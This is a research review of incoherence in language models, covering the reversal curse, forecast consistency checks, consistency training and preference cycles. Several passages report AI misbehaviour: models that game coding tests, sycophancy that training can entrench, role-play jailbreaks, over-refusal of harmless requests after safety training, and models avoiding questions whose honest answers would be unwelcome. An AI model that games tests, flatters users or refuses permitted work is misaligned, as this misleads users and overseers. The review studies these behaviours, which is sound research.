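Language models can give conflicting answers about a single fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. They trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the result, a model given the description was no more likely to produce the right name than random words. The problem also appeared with real people. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

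A model that fails to reverse a fact is only sometimes incoherent. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that Daphne Barrington directed a film when asked about her, but a 0.1% chance when asked who directed the film. That model is incoherent, because no single assignment of probabilities fits both answers. A model that says it doesn't know who directed the film may only have failed to recall something. The failure also counts as incoherence only if the reversed statement follows from the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B in "A is B" doesn't always produce a valid inverse. For example, "every dog is a mammal" doesn't imply that every mammal is a dog.

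### Why next-word training leaves out the reverse direction

When a model trains on the sentence about Daphne Barrington, its score is a sum with one term for each word:

log P(Daphne) + log P(Barrington | Daphne) + … + log P(Time | all the earlier words)

Each term is the log of the probability the model gave to a word after reading only the words before it. Because the name comes first and the title last, the terms measure how well the model predicts the title from the name, but not the name from the title. Two models that predict the title equally well therefore get the same score, even if only one can predict the name from the title. The same tie occurs in the three-option example when the A–C choice never comes up.

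The reverse direction affects the score only if another text mentions the film before its director. Famous facts appear in both orders many times, but most facts are rare. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives this rarity as the reason the problem persists even after training on trillions of words.

A model could still get the reverse direction right if it stored each fact once and could look it up from either end. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, gave models a good opportunity to learn this. One dataset had 20,000 facts, covering 20 relations for each of 1,000 made-up entities. Training included 19,800 facts in both directions and the other 200 in only one. A general method that worked for the 19,800 would also have worked for the 200, but a network trained to predict the next word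 got almost none of the 200 right in reverse. The researchers also trained Gemma 3, a 2025 language model with 4 billion parameters, on three datasets of nonsense words and invented people, and it too scored near zero.

So training penalized thousands of failures of one kind without repairing the failures it didn't penalize. This is strong evidence against transfer from variety alone, at least for facts a model stores in its weights. Models are much better at reversing a fact that appears in their prompt, so they do have the idea of an inverse relation.

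Changing what the model has to predict helps it answer reversed questions. One method hides words anywhere in a sentence and has the model fill them in using the words on both sides. Another shows the model a sentence with blanks, followed by the complete sentence, which it must predict word by word. Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated both methods without hiding the entity that the reversed question asks for. The table gives the percentage of reversed questions that models answered correctly.

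| Dataset | Filling in from both sides | Blanks, then the full sentence | Either method, never hiding that entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up entities | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Backward recall improved only when training scored it. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared a model's internal activity when it recalled a fact forwards and backwards, and found that the two patterns were far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts. Their tests could detect only simple, linear connections between the patterns, so a more complicated link is possible.

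Most other remedies also supply the missing direction. Golovneva and colleagues train a model on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% on one reversal task where Llama, trained to predict the next word, got 0%. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) claims that adding a kind of regularizing example to the training data is enough, even for a single-layer transformer. The 2026 experiments use small models and invented facts, so they don't show how often the largest current models fail on real facts.

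### Comparing forecasts with each other

Researchers can check the consistency of a model's forecasts before anyone knows what will happen. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such checks for models whose answers people can't easily verify. They found that GPT-4's forecasts for a sports record, for example, could go up and down over the years, although a record can only improve. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) turned the idea into a benchmark, which includes these four checks:

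| Check | Example | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | It rains; it doesn't rain | They add up to 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of one question | They are equal |
| Consequence | She wins by at least 5%; she wins by at least 1% | The first is no higher than the second |
| And/or | Rain; wind; both; at least one | Rain + wind = both + at least one |

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that even models that reason at length committed substantial violations on the benchmark, and that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

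In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They asked 14 such questions per stock, each in a separate conversation. Then they calculated the largest profit per dollar of total stakes that a bookmaker could guarantee by betting against the answers.

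In one case a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to either one happening, but the first two add up to only 78.33%. If tickets pay $1, a bookmaker who buys a third of a ticket on each of the first two and sells a third of a ticket on the combination makes 1.1 cents whatever happens. This matches the smallest correction that makes the answers consistent, which raises each of the first two by 1.1 percentage points and lowers the third by the same amount.

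The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The other 13 models were in between, and newer models were not necessarily more consistent. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores (the average squared error of their forecasts) from 0.197 to 0.216. The more consistent models still tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. General ability could explain both consistency and accuracy, and some models may have seen the outcomes in training, which would make them look more accurate than they are.

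Scoring forecasts one at a time penalizes small inconsistencies very little. In the example above, moving each of the three answers by 1.1 points would improve their average Brier score by about 0.00012 whatever the outcome, which is less than a thousandth of a typical score. Training that rewards accuracy favours this correction, but a side effect on other forecasts could easily outweigh the gain.

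The inconsistency was not due to random variation, since GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time, and averaging its attempts reduced the inconsistency only a little. Asking all 14 questions in one conversation removed almost all of it. The model could therefore make its answers consistent when it saw them together, much as models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt. This may also help explain why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) judged most models already reliable on groups of mutually exclusive or nested events.

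Questions that link several events increased inconsistency. Andrews and Sarkar compared equally large sets of questions and found that answers were more inconsistent when the sets included all the parts needed to check a total. Irrelevant remarks could increase inconsistency tenfold. One of the remarks that increased it most came from a user who claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%. Suppose such a remark moves every answer halfway towards 70%. A model that would have given 30% to an event and 70% to its opposite now gives 50% and 70%, which add up to 120%.

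### Repairing forecasts

Adjusting the numbers can make any set of forecasts consistent, but it may also make an accurate forecast worse. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 30% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 40% chance of winning by at least 5%. Setting both to 35% removes the conflict. But if the correct figures are 30% and 20%, the change makes the first forecast wrong, even though it lowers the mean squared error of the two.

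*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a method that instead reconciles forecasts using the reasoning behind them. It generates a group of related questions and has a model answer and explain each one. If the explanation shows that the 40% came from misreading a poll, for example, that forecast should change. The method reportedly improved both consistency and accuracy, while alternatives improved one at the expense of the other.

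Training for accuracy can also make forecasts more consistent. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding a model for forecasts that matched real outcomes reduced its violations on the benchmark, although the reward did not check for consistency. We would expect this if the score assesses each forecast separately and the true probabilities are consistent. The result shows that consistency can spread from some forecasts to others, but training had penalized errors in the same kind of task.

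### Training a model to ignore a hint

A more direct test of transfer is to train away one kind of inconsistency and measure others. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. When the user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, the model would often switch to it and justify it without mentioning the suggestion.

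The researchers asked the model a question without a hint and recorded its response. They then added a hint that favoured a randomly chosen option and trained the model to give the recorded response to the question with the hint. Because the training signal was the model's own earlier response, nobody needed to know the right answer. They used 10,000 pairs of hinted questions and recorded responses, together with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities. They also trained a control model on its own responses to questions without hints.

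They then tested the models on new question sets and on eight biases that training had not included. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often a model gave a wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. For "Are you sure?" and option order, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

| Source of bias | Before | Control | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
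| Earlier example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Black squares beside answers | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Irrelevant fact about an option | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Misleading examples about bets | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answer the model has to explain | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Flawed argument for an answer | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Chua and colleagues report that the eight untrained biases averaged 43 before training, 38 for the control and 27 after training. Judging by the control, about five points of the 16-point drop probably came from further training of any kind. The rest is transfer, because training never penalized those biases.

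The researchers had used 64 slightly different wordings of the suggestion. When they used only one, biases that the training did not target fell by 20% instead of 37%, not much more than the 12% for the control. This fits the argument that diverse training favours a more general method.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied the same training to newer models in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user who is wrong. They also tried a second method, which trains the model so that its internal activity on a question with a hint matches its activity on the same question without one. They trained on three sets of questions and tested on a fourth. The table shows the percentage of the time that each model resisted a wrong suggestion, and its percentage accuracy on the same questions without suggestions.

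| Model | Resisted: before | Matching outputs | Matching activity | Accuracy: before | Matching outputs | Matching activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

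The Gemma models became 10 to 15 points more resistant, usually with no loss of accuracy. Gemini had less room to improve and lost one to three points of accuracy.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests even when the user disguised them, for instance as a role-play. Training Gemini to match its outputs cut the success rate of such attacks on one test from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the correction also spread to harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, which Gemini had been right to answer. The share of these it answered on one test fell from 98.1% to 73.1%, though the researchers attribute part of this fall to how they chose the final version of the model.

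### How far the correction spreads

The biases that fell most in Chua and colleagues' experiment all involve something in the prompt that points to an answer or invites a change of answer. A model can satisfy the training by learning to ignore such cues. Ignoring cues also works for black squares and irrelevant facts, but the model has nothing to ignore when the only change is which option comes first, and its sensitivity to order fell no more than the control's. Chua and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

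So the model didn't learn the more general rule that the same question should get the same answer. Transfer depended on whether the learned method also fitted the new problem, as with the small transformers that became transitive after training on a different task. The spillovers in people's preference reversals were also between tasks of the same kind.

This kind of training also can't resolve conflicts between answers given without hints, because it teaches a model to answer a question with a hint as it would without one. Suppose a model gives 60% to an event and 60% to its opposite without a hint. Perfect training would make it give 60% to both whatever the user says. The training might undo the effect of the remark about a gut feeling, but the inconsistency that Andrews and Sarkar found in plain questions would remain.

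These experiments don't show whether training against hints affects more distant inconsistencies, such as forecasts that contradict each other or facts that a model can recall in only one direction. Irpan and colleagues trained against sycophancy and disguised requests separately, and didn't report whether either kind of training affected the other problem. They also found that training Gemma 3 4B to match its outputs made its internal activity on the two versions of a question less alike. Matching answers can therefore come from different internal processes, which makes it riskier to assume that the model will also give the same answer to a third version. Researchers could test distant transfer with little extra work by running the forecast checks on a model before and after training against hints, with the same kind of control that Chua and colleagues used.

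### When the answers a model agrees on are wrong

Because this training copies a model's usual behaviour, it can also reinforce bad behaviour. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained models to misbehave, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Some models had learned to cheat on tasks, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Matching outputs reduced cheating by 48.5 percentage points on average, and matching internal activity reduced it by 55.2. The same methods increased sycophancy by 10 and 18.8 points in models that were already sycophantic, although the 10-point increase was not statistically significant.

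Africa and Mani suggest that cheating took many different forms and broke down easily when prompts changed, while sycophantic answers followed a stable pattern that training could reinforce. Irpan and colleagues had started with models that usually answered well when the user made no suggestion. Consistency training also changed behaviour it didn't target. Scores on a separate test of compliance with harmful requests rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1.

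Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, propose a method that does try to reconcile a model's ordinary answers with one another. They define the coherence of a set of answers by how well a model can predict them together:

coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2 | answer 1) + …

In one example, someone has to say which sauce goes on burgers and which goes with fries. A model gives a 30% chance to mayonnaise for both and 17.5% to mustard on burgers and ketchup with fries. Mustard is more popular on burgers than mayonnaise, at 35% against 30%, but mayonnaise for both is the more coherent pair, with a score of −1.74 against −2.51. Without the minus signs, these scores are the number of bits needed to describe each pair, so the most coherent set of answers also has the shortest description.

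This is a version of the argument that compact solutions generalize. Qiu and colleagues prove that the shorter the description of a set of answers, the less its accuracy can differ between labelled questions and new ones. They also argue that a pretrained model provides the best available measure of description length, though their proof concerns worst cases and relies on a strong assumption. They didn't compare their method with other ways of favouring simple answers.

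The method searches for coherent answers by repeatedly having a model replace some of its answers after seeing others. Qiu and colleagues tried this on sets of 100 school mathematics problems with a 1-billion-parameter model, without giving it correct answers or changing its weights. After 40 rounds, its accuracy had risen from 24.9% to 35.6%. The best round in each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round required an answer key. The model's developer reports 44.4% on the same benchmark with different prompts, so the method may have recovered an ability that the starting prompts didn't bring out.

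The gain was on the same problems whose answers the method had been revising. Qiu and colleagues tested neither new problems nor other kinds of inconsistency, so the experiment doesn't measure transfer. When the model generated new answers only from its current ones, it sometimes settled on a narrow set that was highly coherent but inaccurate. The researchers reduced this effect by generating half of the new answers from the original prompt.

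Answers that are easy to predict together can contradict each other. A model trained on human writing may have learned that people who take the sure $1 million in the first Allais choice often go for the $5 million in the second. If so, these two answers could be more predictable to it together than a pair that maximizes expected utility. Optimizing for coherence in this sense would then favour the incoherent pair.

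## How consistent the preferences of large language models are

Training a model to forecast accurately also makes its probabilities more consistent with one another, because forecasts have right answers. No fact settles whether a model should prefer a new hospital to a new library, so preferences like this lack that source of consistency. If a model's preferences still fit a single ranking, training may have produced more coherence than it directly rewarded.

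Mantas Mazeika and colleagues claimed to find such rankings in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They made language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 510, which included a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak. They then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a score and treats each choice as a comparison of two scores with random noise added. Suppose A scores one point more than B, B scores one point more than C, and the noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of one point. The function then predicts that the model will choose A over B 84% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 98% of the time. If the model usually chooses A over B and B over C but also C over A, no set of scores will fit its choices well.

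Mazeika and colleagues reported that models' choices were stable and transitive, and that larger and more capable models were more coherent. Four studies from 2026 tested models' preferences in other ways, and their results were more mixed.

### Making an option better

A utility function can fit the choices a model has already made without predicting what it will do when an option changes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by altering outcomes from Mazeika's list. For each outcome, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse versions and three better ones by changing a single feature. For a town getting a new hospital, for example, the seven versions might range from an understaffed clinic to the best hospital in the country. They started with 146 of these sets and kept the 100 for which another model, GPT-5.5, gave judgments that reliably matched the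 intended order.

Each model then chose between each version and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, with each option listed first half the time. For each ladder and statement, a curve shows how often the model chose the ladder's version as it improved. A model that values the feature should never choose a better version less often than a worse one, so the curve should never fall. The table shows the percentage of each model's 3,000 curves that never fell. Nano and Mini are smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

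| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The models nearly always identified the better version. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 picked the better of two versions from the same ladder 99.4% of the time, yet about 41% of its curves fell at some point.

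Model size did not predict success. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and weaker model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, makes the small model's values more coherent, but they did not test this. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models, Nano most of all. It made little difference to Nemotron and Opus, and it lowered GLM-4.5's score by almost nine points, so the benefit may be limited to some models.

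The test is strict, because a curve fails if it falls even once, by any amount. If each of the six steps up a ladder had an independent 8% chance of a fall, only about 61% of curves would pass, close to the average of 59.5% across all models and settings. Many falls may be harmless. If a model chooses the ordinary hospital over a library 90% of the time and a better hospital over the library 85% of the time, it still prefers both hospitals to the library. Its preferences form a cycle only if the second rate falls below 50%, so that it prefers the ordinary hospital to the library, the library to the better hospital, and the better hospital to the ordinary one. Ajayi and colleagues report that models usually chose decisively, which suggests that some falls did cross 50%, but the score doesn't distinguish those from small dips.

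The test is also lenient in that a flat curve passes. If a model would take a cure for malaria over any version of the hospital, its curve stays at zero. Those choices are coherent, but they don't show whether the model consistently values better hospitals more. When the researchers turned reasoning on, the share of curves with a statistically reliable trend fell by 9 to 12 percentage points in the three GPT-5.4 models. Part of these models' improvement may therefore have come from more lopsided choices, which leave fewer opportunities for a curve to fall. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average curve was nearly flat.

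Later training may have repaired much less incoherence in GLM-4.5 than its scores suggest. Only 10.1% of curves passed for the base model, which had only learned to predict text, against 79.5% for the finished model with reasoning off. But the researchers scored the base model from its exact probabilities, so a fall of a hundredth of a percentage point could fail a curve. For the other models they counted choices, which hides such small falls. Rising curves also fitted the base model's choices about as well as they fitted the choices of the best models.

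Scores also varied by topic. With reasoning on, an average of 89% of curves passed for outcomes about life and species, but only 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the text models learn from contains more disagreement about freedom and religion, and that the models reproduce the contradictions. If so, training rewarded the incoherence, as it would reward a model for copying Alice, Bob and Carol's majority votes. But this evidence is limited, since only four ladders concerned life and species, three personal freedom and one religion.

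### Returns, risks and irrelevant features

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios. Each portfolio had only an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how much the return varies, so it is easier to say what should matter in the choice. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

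Some of the tests concerned economic content, such as whether a model prefers a higher return at lower risk. Others checked whether features that shouldn't matter affected the model's choice. In one, the two portfolios were identical, so a model with no bias towards a letter or position would pick each half the time. In another, the researchers added a third portfolio worse than the other two, which shouldn't change the odds between those two. Biologists test this principle, called the constant-ratio rule, by offering decoys to jays and bees. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 12 models, where 1 is perfect.

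| Test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a higher return at lower risk | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Passes through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Has no cycles among three portfolios | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Treats identical portfolios alike | 0.000 | 0.836 |
| Keeps the same odds when a worse portfolio is added | 0.122 | 0.920 |

The models were consistent about economic content, but irrelevant features also affected their choices. Four models showed no cycles in their preferences. However, several models almost always chose the same letter when the portfolios were identical, and every model's odds of choosing one portfolio over another changed when a third was added.

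Choosing the first of two identical portfolios every time isn't incoherent, because the investor gets the same thing either way. The bias toward the first option matters when two different portfolios are almost equally attractive, because their order can then decide which one the model picks. Buchanan and Foster offered most pairs in both orders and averaged the results before they looked for cycles. Their transitivity scores therefore describe the model's ranking with the effect of position removed, while a person who asks only once gets an answer that includes it.

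The score for the added portfolio is

score = 2 / (1 + factor by which the odds change)

A score of 0.5 means that the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three, for example from 3:1 to 1:1. The lowest score, 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, corresponds to a factor of about 15, and the highest, 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, to a change of about 17%.

Those two models also differ in how decisively they choose. A given difference in expected return moved Gemma's log-odds about 38 times as far as Llama's. So if a third portfolio slightly changes how a model values the other two, the odds will move much further in a decisive model. Decisiveness can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was nearly as decisive as Gemma and scored 0.802. Still, a model can score low without reversing its ranking of the two portfolios. Buchanan and Foster conclude that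 the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

In both families where the study allows a comparison within one generation, the larger model scored higher on transitivity but lower on keeping its odds when a worse portfolio appeared. Llama 3.1 rose from 0.994 at 8 billion parameters to a perfect score at 70 billion on transitivity, but fell from 0.920 to 0.763 on the other test. Qwen 3 rose from 0.957 to 0.983 on transitivity between 8 and 14 billion parameters, but fell from 0.644 to 0.322 on the other test. Both larger models were also more decisive, which would help to explain both changes.

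A simple utility function, a portfolio's expected return minus a penalty for risk, explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the preferences of the seven open models. This supports Mazeika's claim within a narrow area, though a function that fits a model's choices about portfolios may not fit its other choices.

### Tasks the model must then do

A model that picks a portfolio in an experiment isn't affected by the result. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models carry out what they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks and started work on it. Each model chose from 900 pairs of questions, mostly from the website Quora, and 720 pairs of tasks from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark.

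The researchers then calculated how often a model's choices among three questions or tasks formed a cycle. More capable models had fewer cycles. For questions, the correlation between a model's score on a general index of AI capability and the logarithm of its cycle rate was −0.67. When they replaced the index with any of six other measures, including the model's release date, the correlation was between −0.64 and −0.82.

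Position bias accounts for some of these cycles. Suppose a model always picks whichever task comes first, and the order of each pair is random. Its choices among three tasks are then three coin flips. Two of the eight possible results are cycles, so the model will cycle a quarter of the time without preferring any task. Llama 3.3 70B came close to this on the professional tasks, where being listed first multiplied a task's odds of being chosen by 257.

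Wang and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models that, given two equally attractive options, would pick the one in their favoured position at least about 76% of the time. This left 14 models for questions, and the correlation weakened only slightly, to −0.60. A second, rank-based measure weakened to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, 13 models remained, with a correlation of −0.25, which could easily be chance (p = 0.42). The study therefore gives moderate evidence that, among models without a strong position bias, more capable ones cycle less over questions, but little evidence that they do over professional tasks.

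The researchers prefer the figures that include every model because they consider a model incoherent whether its cycles come from position bias or from conflicting values. That makes sense for judging whether someone could exploit the model, since a trader who controls the order of the options can use either. But the two problems need different fixes. A model with only position bias may need to learn to ignore order, which consistency training might teach it, while a model with conflicting values has to change how it ranks the tasks.

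Indifference can also produce cycles. A model that is indifferent among three tasks and picks at random between each pair will cycle a quarter of the time, as the monkeys that had eaten their fill may have done. More capable models had stronger preferences on both sets, so some of the decline in cycles may reflect less indifference rather than training having resolved conflicts among their preferences.

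Models that reason before answering had less position bias. If two professional tasks were equally attractive, the average bias would lead models without reasoning to pick the task in the favoured position about 92% of the time, compared with 64% for models with reasoning. Reasoning may help a model identify order as irrelevant, but the reasoning models tested were also more capable on average, and the experiment didn't compare the same model with reasoning on and off.

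### Whether the cycles are only noise

If a model's choices vary at random, some cycles will appear by chance even if it has one consistent ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether chance could explain the cycles they saw. They had seven open models compare 50 items, two at a time, in each of four areas: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. They asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders, and sampled several answers each time.

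Their test checks a rule that choice rates should follow if they come from one ranking with equal noise on every item. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Sampling error will occasionally break this rule, so the researchers simulated how large the violations would be if the choices came from a single ranking.

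The actual violations were larger in nearly all cases. They remained larger when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so the excess didn't just come from mixing different prompts. The excess ranged from an average of 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B comparing cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

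However, a model with a single ranking can break the rule if it is more uncertain about some items than others. Suppose a model always chooses New York over Boston as the larger city but is uncertain about Denver's size. It might choose Boston over Denver 55% of the time and New York over Denver 75% of the time. Because the model always chooses New York over Boston, the rule requires it to choose New York over Denver 100% of the time too. The model breaks the rule, but it still has a single ranking and no cycle. The test is therefore stronger evidence against equal noise on every item than against a single ranking.

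Chawla and colleagues suggest instead that the violations arise because a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one of them for each answer, perhaps because it learned from people with different values. Suppose Alice ranks X above Y above Z, Bob ranks Y above Z above X, and Carol ranks Z above X above Y. A model that answers like each of them a third of the time will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X two thirds of the time each, although every answer comes from a consistent ranking.

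To test this, they fitted statistical models with up to five rankings to the choices on some pairs and used them to predict the choices on others. In most cases, models with several rankings predicted the new choices at least as well as models with one. They also applied the method to human answers to the car dilemmas. The largest group of answers protected vulnerable people, such as children, while a smaller group protected people of high status, such as doctors. Gemma 4 31B had only one ranking on these dilemmas, and it resembled the largest human group's.

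But Gemma 4 still broke the rule on those dilemmas, by about 3.3 percentage points more than a single ranking with equal noise would allow. OLMo 3 also appeared to have a single ranking of half-lives, and it exceeded the limit there by 7.7 points. A mixture of rankings can't explain violations in a model that has only one. On factual questions, the separate rankings may also reflect incomplete knowledge. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, which looks much like uncertainty about Denver.

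Adding up how often a model makes each of the three choices in a cycle could show whether a mixture of consistent rankings might explain the cycle. Each consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three choices, so a mixture's rates can add up to at most 200%. The rates for Alice, Bob and Carol add up to exactly 200%. If a model makes each choice 90% of the time, the total is 270%, which no such mixture could produce.

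### Why the results differ

Mazeika's claim and the later results could all be true of the same model. Suppose a model prefers a hospital to a library, a library to a park and a hospital to a park, so its preferences contain no cycle. It might still choose the library over the same hospital with a better emergency ward, or choose the park over the library when the park is listed first. A model can have no cycles on a fixed list of options and still choose inconsistently when an option changes or the same options are presented differently.

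| Study | What the test varies | Larger or more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Pairs from a fixed list | More coherent |
| Ajayi and colleagues | One feature of an option | No clear trend |
| Buchanan and Foster | Portfolios, their order and an added option | Fewer cycles but less steady odds, in two families |
| Wang and colleagues | Pairs from a fixed list of tasks | Fewer cycles, though position bias may explain this for professional tasks |
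| Chawla and colleagues | Repeated choices across wordings and orders | The smallest model did worst, with no clear trend among the rest |

The pattern suggests that greater capability reduces preference cycles more reliably than it makes preferences carry over to altered options. Models may have learned to rank familiar outcomes without learning a general way to work out how much each feature is worth. The pattern could also come from differences in the models, topics and scoring methods the studies used. Running all the tests on one set of models would separate these explanations.

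The altered options matter most for the dispute about selection because they show whether consistency in some choices extends to others. The learner that stores one number per option has no cycles in its preferences, but it has no basis for assigning a number to an improved hospital. A learner that calculates a hospital's value from its features could value the improved one the same way.

### Preferences and repeatable errors

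Anthropic's "hot mess" study also measures incoherence, but defines it as the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts. This share rose sharply in attempts where a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question, but fell modestly when Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget.

This does not contradict the gains that reasoning brought to GPT-5.4's preferences, because the two studies measure different things. Turning reasoning on is also more like raising a model's reasoning budget than like selecting the attempts that ran long. A model may reason for longer because it is struggling, in which case the length is a sign of trouble rather than its cause.

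Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the transformers got larger, their bias shrank much faster than their variance. This suggests that, at least on a simple artificial task, a larger model can have a more accurate goal and still pursue it erratically.

Combining several attempts reduces variance, and the researchers suggest doing this to get more coherent behaviour where actions can be undone. It would make preferences more consistent only if the inconsistency is random, because a cycle that appears in every attempt will also appear in the combined answers.

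### What the models were trained on

None of these studies can show that an incoherence survived because training never penalized it, since most developers publish neither the full text they train on nor the feedback they use in later training. Wang and colleagues also had no base models to test, so they couldn't tell which preferences came from learning to predict text and which came from later training.

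Position bias, such as picking the first task 90% of the time, could arise in three ways. Training may never have penalized the bias, because the order of the options seldom affected the score. Training may have rewarded it, if the first option in the training examples was more often the right one. Or training may have penalized it too weakly to remove it. Only the first explanation would support the argument that selection removes only the incoherence it penalizes.

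Consistent choices are just as hard to interpret. All 12 of Buchanan and Foster's models preferred a higher return at lower risk, but they may have learned this preference directly from financial writing, which often recommends it. If so, the result would not show that coherence had spread from other kinds of choices.

Wang and colleagues found that models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, models would choose a question with little risk of this about 86% of the time. The researchers suggest that training has stopped models from flattering users openly but has shifted the same tendency to a less obvious form. The avoidance resembles what the selection argument predicts training will leave behind. Users normally give a model one question rather than a choice, so it is plausible that training never scored the avoidance. However,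 the researchers don't know what the training scored, and the avoidance is a consistent preference that nobody intended rather than an incoherence.

Researchers could learn more from models whose training they can inspect or control. The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo 3's training data, so researchers could search it for choices like those on which the model's preferences form cycles. Training is less likely to have penalized incoherence in choices that are rare in the data than in common ones, though a search for matching words might miss examples that taught the same preference in different words.

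Another approach is to train a model further on data whose contents are known. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its later choices matched the targets closely. They defined each target with a consistent utility function, so scoring the choices one pair at a time was enough to change the model's overall pattern of choices. A follow-up could train a model only on pairs of portfolios and measure, before and after, how much adding a worse third portfolio shifts the odds of it choosing one of the original two over the other. If the shift were smaller after training, that would be evidence that consistency learned on pairs transfers to choices among three, whatever the model had learned before.
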